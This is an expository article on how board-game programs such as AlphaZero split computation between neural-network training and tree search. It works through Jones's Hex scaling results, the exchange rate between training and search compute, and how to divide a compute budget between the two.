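# Training compute versus search compute in board-game systems, and what the trade says about amortized and direct optimization

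## How a game-playing program divides work between a network and a search

The strongest programs for chess, Go and similar board games combine a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs promising moves and a forecast of the result. The search examines possible continuations from the current position before the program moves. The standard example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started from random play and learned entirely from games against itself.

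A developer can make such a program stronger by using more computation to train the network beforehand (training compute) or by letting the search examine more positions at each move (search compute). The two are partly interchangeable. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that in the board game Hex, a program with ten times the training compute needed only about one-fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well.

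Chess programs before AlphaZero put nearly all their work into search. Stockfish, the computer-chess champion of 2016, scored positions with a fast formula that its programmers had built and tuned largely by hand, and it searched about 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero searched about 80 thousand, because it ran a large network on each position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish at a minute a move. AlphaZero thus won the match by evaluating far fewer positions with more computation on each, though the programs did not have equal compute. It ran on four of Google's TPU chips, which specialise in neural-network arithmetic, while Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads.

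### What the network computes

The network is a function with adjustable weights $\theta$. It takes a position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds one probability for each move. In chess it has 4,672 entries, enough for every move the rules could allow, and the program sets the entries for illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The number $v$ estimates the result of the game for the player to move, where $-1$ is a loss, $0$ a draw and $+1$ a win. The part of the network that produces $\mathbf{p}$ is called the policy network, and the part that produces $v$ is called the value network. In AlphaZero the two share most of their layers, so one evaluation produces both $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$.

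A program can play without search by evaluating each position once with the network and choosing the move with the highest probability. Such a player is called a raw policy.

### One visit to the search tree

AlphaZero's search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It builds a tree from the current position, in which each node is a position and each edge is a move. The term "Monte Carlo" comes from older versions, which judged a position by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind Go program that directly preceded AlphaZero, replaced the random games with the network's value.

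The search proceeds in visits, which many papers call simulations. For every edge $(s,a)$, it stores the visit count $N(s,a)$, the mean value $Q(s,a)$ from those visits, and the prior $P(s,a)$, which is the network's probability for the move. Each visit has four steps.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program repeatedly follows the edge with the highest score until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
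2. **Expansion.** It adds that position as a new node, with an edge for each legal move.
3. **Evaluation.** It runs the network once on the new position. The probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ become the priors on the new edges. If the game is over at that point, the program uses the true result and needs no network.
4. **Backup.** It carries the value $v$ back up the path to the root, adds one to each visit count on the way and updates each mean. The sign flips at every level, since a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

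The score in the selection step follows a rule named PUCT. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give it in this form:

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

The first term, $Q(s,a)$, is the search's current estimate of the move's value. The second is an exploration bonus that grows with the prior $P(s,a)$ and with the total number of visits to all moves $b$ from the same position, and shrinks as the move itself is visited. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ scales the bonus. The search therefore mostly follows the priors at first, then depends more on the measured values as visits accumulate and the bonus shrinks.

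When the search has used up its visits, the program plays the root move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest mean value, because a high mean can come from a single lucky evaluation. A move collects many visits only if it continues to evaluate well as the search returns to it.

### A search that overturns the first choice

Braun (2026) describes a typical case in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*. The network prefers a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply and shifts its visits to a safer move.

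Suppose move A wins the pawn and has a prior of 0.6. Move B is a quiet alternative with a prior of 0.3, and move C has a prior of 0.1. The example uses $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$ and gives unvisited moves a mean of zero. It follows Braun's version of the formula, which keeps the quantity under the square root at 1 or more so that the priors count on the first visit. The position after A is first evaluated as good ($+0.3$), but the evaluation after the opponent's reply is bad ($-0.7$), and another line later gives $-0.5$. Every evaluation below B is $+0.2$. All values are from the point of view of the player choosing at the root.

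| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.424 | 0.141 | B | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.146 | 0.460 | 0.173 | B | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.200 | B | +0.2 |
| 6 | 0.247 | 0.368 | 0.224 | B | +0.2 |
| 7 | 0.290 | 0.347 | 0.245 | B | +0.2 |
| 8 | 0.329 | 0.332 | 0.265 | B | +0.2 |
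| 9 | 0.366 | 0.321 | 0.283 | A | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.329 | 0.300 | B | +0.2 |

The second visit goes one move deeper below A and reaches the opponent's reply, which lowers A's mean from $+0.3$ to $-0.2$. On the third visit, A's score is $-0.2 + 0.6 \times \sqrt{2}/3 = 0.083$ and B's is $0 + 0.3 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.424$, so the search turns to B. By the ninth visit, A's bonus has grown enough for the search to try A again, and the result is again poor.

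After ten visits, B has seven and A has three. The raw policy would have played A. So would a program that looked one move ahead and compared values, because A scores $+0.3$ at that depth and B only $+0.2$. The problem with A appears only at the second move of lookahead. Move C has no visits yet; if B's mean stays at 0.2, C gets its first on visit twelve.

### Training the network on the search

In the example, the network's probabilities for the three moves were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search's visit shares were 0.3, 0.7 and 0. The self-play loop works because the visit shares are usually a better policy than the network's probabilities, and training moves the network toward them.

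In AlphaZero the loop runs as follows. The current network plays games against itself, using a search of 800 visits for every move. For each position the program records the visit shares $\boldsymbol\pi$, and when the game ends it records the result $z$. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

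The first term penalises the gap between forecast and result. The second, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. The third penalises large weights, and its constant $c$ is unrelated to $c_{\text{puct}}$. In the example, the second term starts at 1.00 and would fall to 0.61 if $\mathbf{p}$ matched $\boldsymbol\pi$. A gradient step on it raises the probability of B and lowers those of A and C. Training a network to reproduce the output of a slower, stronger system is called distillation.

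The updated network goes back into the search, which then starts from better priors and values and so produces better targets. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the gain from each round as small. The gains add up over many rounds; AlphaZero's chess run took nine hours and 44 million games.

A loop like this could get stuck if the network gives a good move almost no probability, because the search then seldom tries the move and the visit shares reinforce its low probability. To prevent this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root during self-play and picks moves in proportion to their visit shares. In match play, it takes the most visited move.

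### Expert iteration in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber developed the same loop at University College London, independently of DeepMind, and described it in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They called it expert iteration and tried it on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells and the first to connect their own two opposite sides wins. The search is the "expert" and the network is the "apprentice". In each round, the apprentice plays games to generate positions, the expert searches those positions, and a new apprentice trains on the expert's output. The new apprentice then guides the expert's search in the next round.

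Anthony and colleagues' preliminary experiments are more informative here than their final program because they test parts of the loop separately. They began with a plain MCTS on a 9×9 board, with 10,000 visits per move, random playouts and no network, and trained a network to imitate it. One version learned from the move the search had chosen, and another from the share of visits the search gave each move. The two predicted the search's move about equally well (47.0% and 47.7% errors), but the second was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, the usual rating scale for such programs. Anthony and colleagues' explanation is that training on visit shares penalizes the network only slightly for confusing two nearly equal moves, so it can become more accurate in positions where the choice matters.

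With more data, the imitating network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, using a single evaluation per move against the search's 10,000 visits, although that search was a weak one. Adding the network to the search halved its speed, but the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. Doubling the plain search's visits also halves its speed, and that version won only 56%.

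### Amortized and direct optimization

The two components correspond to two general ways of solving an optimization problem. Direct optimization computes the answer when the problem arrives, by comparing the options against an objective:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A(s)} J(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the current position, $A(s)$ is the set of legal moves, and $J(s,a)$ measures how good move $a$ is. The program does all this work for one position and has to repeat it for the next.

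Amortized optimization learns in advance a function that maps each problem to its answer:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\big[\, \ell\big(f_\theta(s),\, y(s)\big) \,\big]$$

$D$ is a distribution of positions, $y(s)$ is a target answer for each position $s$, such as the visit shares, and $\ell$ measures the error. The minimisation over weights happens once, before play. Each new answer then requires one evaluation of $f_{\theta^*}$. The term "amortized" comes from accounting, where it means spreading a large initial expense over every later use.

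Jones uses this difference to explain why training and search compute could trade at roughly comparable rates. He had thought of search compute as much "cheaper" than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he thought the key distinction was that search has to get only one position right, while training has to improve the answer across the whole distribution of positions.

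AlphaZero uses both kinds of optimization. The prior is an amortized answer, and the PUCT formula reduces its influence as visits accumulate. If B in the example had 700 of the 800 visits, its bonus would be about 0.012, compared with a mean of 0.2. The search still depends on the network, though, because the means consist almost entirely of the same network's values. The only outside information comes from positions where the game has ended. A longer search therefore corrects the policy much more readily than it corrects a mistake that the value network makes throughout a region of the tree. It is disputed whether the two kinds of optimization correspond to two kinds of system, and AlphaZero is hard to classify because it runs each inside the other.

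### Measuring strength

Comparing a gain from training with a gain from search takes a common scale, and the usual one is Elo. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that A wins is

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. A lead of 200 points gives $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5})$, about 76%. Where draws are possible they count as half a win, and the formula gives the expected score. (The AlphaZero preprint prints the formula with $e$ in place of 10, which would turn a 200-point lead into 62%. The AlphaGo Zero paper equates 200 points with 75%, so the base-10 version is almost certainly the one DeepMind used.)

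Only differences between ratings carry information. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no prediction, so a rating of 3,000 in one pool of players need not mean the same strength as 3,000 in another. Jones avoids this problem in Hex by setting perfect play at zero, which he can do because the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The scale also assumes that strength is transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C by a predictable margin. This assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, where ratings are meaningless. Chess has a milder problem, since strong players draw so often that real differences in strength produce only small differences in rating.

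### Counting compute

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication. For search the count is simple. If one network evaluation costs $F$ operations and the program makes $n$ visits, a move costs about

$$C_{\text{search}} \approx n F$$

Many papers report only $n$. Braun does so because a fixed number of visits means the same amount of search on any hardware. That works for a single network, but it is misleading when comparing networks of different sizes. One of Jones's smaller networks, with two layers of 512 neurons, is enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board and takes about 500,000 operations per evaluation. A Go network of the usual size takes about 2 billion. A search of 64 visits therefore takes 32 million operations with Jones's network and 128 billion with the Go network.

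Training compute has to include the self-play games, and these dominate. Suppose the program generates $M$ positions, each with a search of $n$ visits, and the training procedure uses each position $r$ times. A training step costs roughly three evaluations, by a common rule of thumb, because it has to run the network forward and then compute the gradient. So

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx M F\,(n + 3r)$$

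With AlphaZero's 800 visits per move, the $3r$ is nearly negligible unless the procedure reuses each position many times. Silver and colleagues also devoted most of their hardware to playing, using 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's games and 64, of a newer generation, to train the network. Braun's chess program, which trained on eight graphics processors for two and a half days, made about 100 billion visits and presented 836.6 million positions to the network for learning. That is about 120 visits per presentation, so playing took up to 40 times as much arithmetic as learning.

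Training compute in this setting is therefore mostly search compute, used earlier and on other positions. If the small Hex network from the earlier example trains once on each of a billion positions from self-play with 64 visits a move, the run takes about $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations. A single move in a later game takes $3.2 \times 10^{7}$, so training uses about as much compute as searching for a billion moves.

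## How strength grows with training compute in Hex

Jones wanted to know whether small experiments could predict the results of large ones. By 2021 researchers had found scaling laws for images and language, which are formulas that predict a network's performance from its size, its data or its training compute. Those researchers scaled the network but kept the problem the same. Jones planned to scale both, so he needed a game that comes in many sizes.

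The rules of Hex are the same on a board of any width. They are also simple enough for a graphics processor to play thousands of games at once, whereas chess and Go have special rules (castling, ko) that make a fast implementation complicated and prone to bugs. Hex is still a difficult game, and computers overtook human players on large boards only in 2020.

### The experiment

Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's self-play loop, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He varied training compute by changing the network's width, its depth and the length of the run. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons, with lower limits on the smaller boards. During each run he saved snapshots of the network at points spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale of compute. A run that reached its compute limit produced 21 snapshots, and the whole study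 produced 2,800.

The training took about 500 hours in total on consumer graphics cards. The fastest agent on the 9×9 board came within 50 Elo points of perfect play after about three hours on one card.

Every agent used 64 search visits per move, both in self-play and in the matches that set its rating. The published code has a known bug in how it calculates one of the search's constants, which probably affects the results and explains why the study's $c_{\text{puct}}$ of 1/16 is so far from the values in other work.

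To rate the snapshots, Jones had each one play 1,024 games against every other snapshot for the same board size, about 700 million games in total. The first player in Hex can always force a win. Human players usually cancel this advantage with the "pie rule", which lets the second player swap sides after the first move. Jones instead had each snapshot move first in half of its games against each opponent, so two perfect players would split their games evenly.

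These ratings are on a scale where MoHex is rated zero. To set that scale, the best agents on each board played 128 games against MoHex and won about half. With that many games, the margin of error is about 50 Elo points either way.

### Whether the ratings could mislead

Elo assumes that strength is transitive, and this assumption could fail in self-play. A network might learn to beat the styles in its own pool without getting closer to perfect play. Its rating would then depend on which opponents were in the pool, and some of the apparent growth of strength with compute could be an artefact.

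Jones checked for non-transitivity in an appendix and kept the Elo ratings for his main results. The design also gives some protection against non-transitivity, because each agent played every rival on its board, not only those close to it in strength, and the strongest agents played a perfect player directly.

It is impractical to rate weak agents by their games against perfect play, although rating every agent that way would avoid the problem. An agent 2,000 points below MoHex should win about one game in 100,000, so it would almost certainly lose all 1,024 games, and its results would not distinguish it from other weak agents. The lower part of the scale therefore has to rely on chains of comparisons between imperfect players, and it is the part most exposed to a failure of transitivity.

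### The compute frontier

Each training run follows a rough S-curve. The agent starts at random play, improves steadily for a while and then levels off. Jones took the best rating that any agent reached at each level of training compute, across all the networks he tried, and called the resulting curve the compute frontier. A better training recipe could raise the frontier.

On every board the frontier has the same shape: flat at random play, then a straight climb against the logarithm of compute, then flat again at perfect play. Jones fitted all seven boards at once with what he calls a change-point model. For a board with $b$ cells on each side and training compute $C$ in FLOP, the fitted version is

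$$\text{plateau}(b) = -270\,b + 570$$

$$\text{incline}(b, C) = 510 \log_{10} C - 430\,b - 4400$$

$$\text{Elo}(b, C) = \min\big(0,\ \max(\text{plateau}(b),\ \text{incline}(b, C))\big)$$

The first line gives the rating of random play, the second gives the rise in rating with training compute, and the third keeps the predicted rating between those of random and perfect play.

On the 9×9 board, the plateau is at −1,860 and the incline is $510 \log_{10} C - 8270$. At $10^{12}$ FLOP the incline gives −2,150, which is below the plateau, so the model predicts random play. At $10^{15}$ FLOP it gives −620, a rating at which an agent wins about 2.7% of games against a perfect player. The incline reaches zero, the rating of perfect play, at $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, and training beyond that adds no strength.

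The table shows the largest network and longest run that Jones allowed on each board, followed by the values that his fitted parameters imply.

| Board | Largest network (layers × neurons) | Compute limit per run (FLOP) | Random play (Elo) | Improvement begins (FLOP) | Perfect play (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 4 × 2 | 10¹² | −240 | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 4×4 | 4 × 16 | 10¹³ | −510 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10¹² |
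| 5×5 | 8 × 16 | 3 × 10¹³ | −780 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 7.0 × 10¹² |
| 6×6 | 8 × 128 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | −1,050 | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 4.9 × 10¹³ |
| 7×7 | 8 × 512 | 10¹⁶ | −1,320 | 8.7 × 10¹¹ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 8×8 | 8 × 512 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | −1,590 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 9×9 | 8 × 1,024 | 10¹⁷ | −1,860 | 3.7 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |

The main result is that, while strength is climbing, ten times the training compute adds about 500 Elo points (510 in the fit), and the same slope fits every board.

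Larger boards need more compute to reach the same rating. Each added row lowers ratings on the incline by 430 points at the same compute. Since a tenfold increase in compute adds 510 points, making up the difference takes $10^{430/510}$, or about 7, times the compute. Perfect play on 9×9, which has six more rows than 3×3, therefore needs over 100,000 times as much training compute.

Jones's text doesn't match his fitted parameters at the bottom of the curve, and the parameters are the safer guide. He writes that each added row quadruples the compute needed to improve on random play and widens the gap between random and perfect play by 500 points. The parameters give a factor of about 2 and an increase of about 270 points. The figures in the text are also inconsistent with each other. If each row multiplies the compute for perfect play by 7 and the compute for the first improvement by 4, the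 ratio between the two grows by a factor of 7/4, which is worth only about 120 points at the fitted slope. The 270-point figure is consistent with the ratings he plots, which all lie between about −2,000 and 0. At 500 points per row, six extra rows would spread the ratings over more than 3,000 points.

A good fit alone would be weak evidence that the boards share one slope, because the model uses one slope for all of them regardless. Jones ran a stronger test by fitting the model to the smaller boards only and comparing its predictions with the frontiers he had measured on the larger ones. The error started small and fell exponentially as he added boards to the fit. Extended to 11×11, the formula gives about $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP for perfect play, but MoHex could not confirm this because it does not play perfectly on boards that large.

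Jones found no sudden jump in strength as compute increased. Before the study, he had thought strength might jump at some level of compute, when a network learned a key insight about the game. He says the smooth growth may be specific to Hex and its simple rules, but *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength follows a power law, fully or in part, in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers.

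### A model with random numbers

Jones also describes the slope in terms of win rate. On the incline, an agent needs about twice its opponent's training compute to win two-thirds of their games. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to him that the same is true of a very simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins.

Suppose A has two units of compute and B has one. Between them they draw three numbers, and each of the three is equally likely to be the highest. Two belong to A, so A wins with probability 2/3. In general, if A draws $n$ numbers and B draws $m$, A holds $n$ of the $n+m$ equally likely candidates:

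$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{n}{n+m} = \frac{1}{1 + m/n}$$

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with $m/n$ in place of $10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10} \frac{n}{m}$$

Ten times the compute therefore adds exactly 400 Elo points, and doubling it adds about 120. The ratings are also transitive, because a player's strength is the number of draws it gets.

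Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove the same result as a theorem about repeated attempts at a task. If one side keeps the best of $n$ independent attempts and the other keeps the best of $m$, the difference between them is $400 \log_{10}(n/m)$ Elo. The theorem assumes that all attempts' scores come from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. If each attempt also uses the same amount of compute, ten times as much compute gains 400 points. The slope is the same whether good attempts are rare or common, because the argument uses only the order of the scores and not the shape of their distribution.

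Jones suggests that Hex might work similarly. Each agent would have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and the agent that picked the better strategy would win. For now, he considers the match with his data a coincidence.

### How close the match is

The measured slope is 500, and the random-numbers model's is 400. On the standard Elo scale, a slope of 500 means that doubling the compute multiplies the odds of winning by $2^{500/400} = 2.38$, so the player with twice the compute wins 70% of games rather than 67%. Jones's "2/3" is therefore a rounded figure. The gap is wider at a thousandfold difference in compute, where the model gives odds of 1,000 to 1 and the measured slope gives about 5,600 to 1.

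This comparison depends on which Elo scale Jones used, and his paper never states the formula. The appendix on transitivity equates a gap of 2,000 points with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, while the standard formula gives one in 100,000. The figure may just be rough. If it is exact, 333 points would correspond to odds of 10 to 1, and doubling compute would give a win rate of 74%, which is further from the model. The measured slope is therefore steeper than the model's on either reading.

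One explanation for a steeper slope is that more training gives an agent better strategies, as well as more of them. The model assumes that every draw comes from the same distribution, however much compute a player has. There is no obvious reason this should hold for a network that has trained for longer.

A more mundane explanation is that fixing search at 64 visits does not fix the compute used per move. Agents further up the frontier tend to have larger networks, so they use more compute on every move as well as in training, and the 500 points include the benefit of both. Jones separately measured how training and search compute trade against each other on the 9×9 board. That fit implies only about 300 points per tenfold increase in training compute when search compute stays constant, so an agent with twice the training compute would win 63% of games. The random-draw model's 400 points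 lies between the two measurements, so whether strength grows faster or slower in Hex than in the model depends on whether visits or search compute is held fixed.

The random-numbers model also describes only how strength grows before agents reach perfect play. It has no upper limit on strength, so a player with twice as many draws always wins two-thirds of the time. In Hex, two agents that both play perfectly split their games evenly, even if one had a hundred times the training. The model also doesn't explain why an extra row on the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 7.

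## How much search a unit of training replaces

Every Hex match so far used 64 visits per move, so the ratings could not show how much of a program's strength came from training and how much from search. Jared Kaplan, who led an early study of scaling laws for language models, suggested that Jones vary the two separately. The experiment took little extra work because the networks were already trained.

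### Rating the same networks with different searches

Jones took snapshots from the 9×9 board and rated each one with search trees that doubled in size from 1 node to 512, with one node per visit. Each snapshot's weights stayed fixed, so any change in its rating came from the search.

He plots the results for four snapshots, whose networks range from a single neuron to two layers of 128 neurons. Each snapshot's rating follows an S-curve against the logarithm of search compute, changing slowly at first, then climbing, then leveling off.

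One such curve gives the value of search to one network. To compare search with training, Jones combined the snapshots and found the least compute, in training and in search, with which any of them reached a given rating. The points for one rating form a line of equal strength. With both budgets on logarithmic scales the lines are close to straight and parallel, and he summarises them all in one equation:

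$$\log_{10} S = -1.2 \log_{10} T + 0.004\,R + 29$$

Here $T$ is training compute in FLOP, $S$ is search compute per move, and $R$ is the Elo rating, with perfect play at zero. If $T$ rises tenfold and $R$ stays the same, $\log_{10} S$ falls by 1.2, so $S$ falls by a factor of about 16. Jones reports a factor of about 15. Conversely, ten times the search replaces about seven times the training.

The S-curves produce straight lines because each line draws on many network snapshots. As the budgets change, a different snapshot reaches the rating with the least compute, and the line touches each snapshot's curve only where that snapshot is the best choice. The compute frontier in training is constructed the same way.

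The trade stops at a search of one node, since a program has to evaluate the position at least once to choose a move. Suppose a program starts with 512 visits per move and its network stays the same size. Ten times the training cuts the search to about 32 visits, and a hundred times cuts it to 2. Another tenfold increase would imply an eighth of a visit, which is below the minimum of one. Once the search reaches that minimum, only a smaller network can reduce the compute per move.

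### What a tenfold increase in search is worth

Straight, evenly spaced lines mean that the rating is a sum of two logarithms:

$$R = a \log_{10} T + b \log_{10} S + c$$

Along a line of equal strength the two changes cancel, so $a/b$ equals the logarithm of the exchange rate, $\log_{10} 15 = 1.18$. The exchange rate gives only this ratio. Dividing the compute frontier's 500 points per tenfold increase in training by 1.18 would give a $b$ of about 425 points per tenfold increase in search.

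That derivation uses only published figures, but it is wrong. Solving Jones's equation for the rating gives

$$R = 300 \log_{10} T + 250 \log_{10} S - 7250$$

so ten times the search is worth about 250 points. The printed coefficients are rounded, but rounding can only move $b$ between about 220 and 290. The plotted lines also disagree with 425. Lines 250 points apart are a factor of 10 apart in search compute, and with $b$ at 425 they would be only a factor of 4 apart.

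The frontier's slope is too steep for this purpose because it also includes the benefit of the extra search compute that larger networks use. If the compute per evaluation grows along the frontier as $T^k$, the frontier's slope is $a + bk$. Setting $300 + 250k$ equal to the fitted 510 gives $k = 0.84$, so a frontier agent with ten times the training compute has a network that needs about seven times as much compute to run. This growth rate is an inference from two separate fits, and it implies that most of the additional training compute on the frontier goes to larger networks rather than more games.

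The sum of logarithms can also be written as a product. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* notes, a rating that rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute is a power law in playing strength $\gamma$, where player A beats player B with probability $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A + \gamma_B)$. On the standard Elo scale $\gamma$ is $10^{R/400}$, so the Hex equation becomes

$$\gamma \propto T^{0.75}\, S^{0.625}$$

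A program with twice the search compute should therefore beat the original version in 61% of games. This figure applies in the middle of the measured range. The value of $b$ varies for a single network, because its S-curve flattens at both ends.

### A factor of 64 in the search figures

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted a curve to one of these snapshots, the network with two layers of 128 neurons. Their formula joins power laws with smooth bends. With one bend, it is

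$$y = a + b x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}$$

where $x$ is the number of visits and $y$ the Elo rating. (The letters $a$ and $b$ are unrelated to those above.) The bend is at $d_1$, and $f_1$ sets how gradual it is. The exponents $c_0$ and $c_1$ set the slopes on either side.

Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough bends their formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. Predicting ratings that weren't used in the fit is a better test. They fitted the formula only to the smaller searches and report that it accurately predicted the ratings at the larger ones. This suggests that a developer could estimate the benefit of a large search from a few small ones, at least for this network. The result doesn't test the exchange rate between training and search, because the amount of training stays the same.

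They also plot the ratings against search compute, which they calculate by multiplying the number of visits by about 4,120,000 operations per node. That number looks wrong, because Jones gives only about 500,000 operations for an evaluation with a much larger network, which has two layers of 512 neurons. Shrinking the layers from 512 neurons to 128 leaves a sixteenth of the connections between them and a quarter of those to the input and output, so an evaluation should take between 31,000 and 125,000 operations.

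Dividing 4,120,000 by 64 gives about 64,000, which is within that range. Training used 64 visits per move, so 4,120,000 is probably the compute for a whole training search, mistaken for the compute for one node.

The same factor seems to be present in Jones's equation. On his frontier, an agent with $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP of training reaches −500 Elo with 64 visits. The equation gives $5.2 \times 10^{8}$ operations per move for that agent, or 8.2 million per visit, which is 16 times what a network large enough for perfect play needs. Dividing by 64 again gives 128,000 per visit, a plausible figure for a network at that point on the frontier. Rounding in the coefficients could produce a discrepancy this large, so the check isn't conclusive, but it agrees with the one on Caballero and colleagues' figure.

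The exchange rate is the same either way. If every search cost is too high by the same factor, correcting the costs moves all the lines down by the same distance on a logarithmic scale and doesn't change their slope. The error affects only absolute amounts of compute, and the calculations below divide the equation's search costs by 64.

### Dividing a compute budget

A developer who needs a program of a certain strength has to decide how much of its compute to spend before the first game. The answer depends on how many moves the program will play. If it plays $N$ moves, the total is

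$$C = T + N S, \qquad S = K T^{-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is 1.18 for a fifteenfold exchange rate and $K$ depends on the required strength. More training raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest combination:

$$1 - \alpha N K T^{-\alpha - 1} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \alpha N S$$

Training should therefore take a share $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the total, which is 54%, and all the searches together should take the other 46%. (The equation's rounded slope of 1.2 would give 55% and 45%.)

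*Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, proves the general rule that if $\beta$ orders of magnitude of training replace $\alpha$ orders of magnitude of search, training should take $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of the compute. The essay uses this rule to explain why companies that run language models might spend similar amounts on training and on answering users.

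The shares stay the same however many moves the program plays, but the amounts don't. Substituting $S$ back into the condition gives

$$T = (\alpha K N)^{1/(1+\alpha)} \propto N^{0.46}, \qquad S \propto N^{-0.54}$$

To minimize total compute, a program that will play a hundred times as many moves should get about eight times as much training and do about a twelfth as much search per move. Total compute then rises about eightfold. The table gives the combinations of training and search that use the least total compute for a 9×9 Hex program at −500 Elo, calculated from Jones's equation with the correction for the search axis.

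| Moves to be played | Training (FLOP) | Search per move (FLOP) | All searches together (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10⁹ | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 9.0 × 10⁵ | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ |

The absolute figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because they depend on rounded coefficients and on the factor of 64. The growth from one row to the next is more reliable, because it depends only on the exchange rate.

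Even the first row's hundred million moves amount to at least 2.4 million games of Hex, since a player makes at most 41 moves per game on a 9×9 board. For a match of a thousand games, the formula gives less training than anything in the plotted range and a search far larger than 512 visits, so Jones's data can't confirm it. The last row is close to the other limit, since its search budget is enough for fewer than two evaluations of a network with two layers of 512 neurons.

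The exact split between training and search matters little. Dividing the compute evenly raises the total by less than half a percent. Training with half the best amount raises it by 31%, because each search has to be larger, and training with twice the best amount raises it by 28%. The total rises quickly beyond that range, and a program trained with a tenth of the best amount uses about seven times as much compute overall.

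The rule requires the exchange rate to hold near the chosen combination, but not elsewhere. Epoch AI thinks its conclusion is most likely to fail when one kind of compute can no longer be traded for the other. In Hex this happens at the one-node floor, where a program already plays from a single evaluation and can't search less. Each further move then adds the same amount of search compute, and search's share of the total rises above 46%. The rule also assumes that the developer knows $N$ in advance and that an operation costs the same whenever it is performed. In practice demand is uncertain, and compute bought later tends to be cheaper.

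### One position against the whole distribution

The worked numbers support part of Jones's explanation that search has only one position to get right, while training has a whole distribution.

The program at −500 Elo used $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP of training and uses about $8.2 \times 10^{6}$ FLOP of search per move. To play a move at −250, it could search ten times as much, which takes another $7.4 \times 10^{7}$ FLOP. Alternatively, the developer could have trained it with 6.8 times the compute, which takes another $10^{16}$ FLOP. For a single move, the extra training takes more than 100 million times as much compute as the extra search, so Jones was right to expect search to need less. But the extra training is done once and benefits every later move, so it takes less compute in total after about 135 million moves.

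The gap is this large because training compute is mostly self-play search. Dividing training compute by the compute for one move gives roughly the number of positions the program searched during training, about 200 million here. Each of the 81 cells on a 9×9 board can be empty or hold a stone of either colour, which allows about $4 \times 10^{38}$ arrangements. Most could never occur in a real game, but the program still encountered only a negligible fraction of those that could. The network therefore has to generalise from the searched positions to the rest, so a long training run does more than carry out many separate searches in advance.

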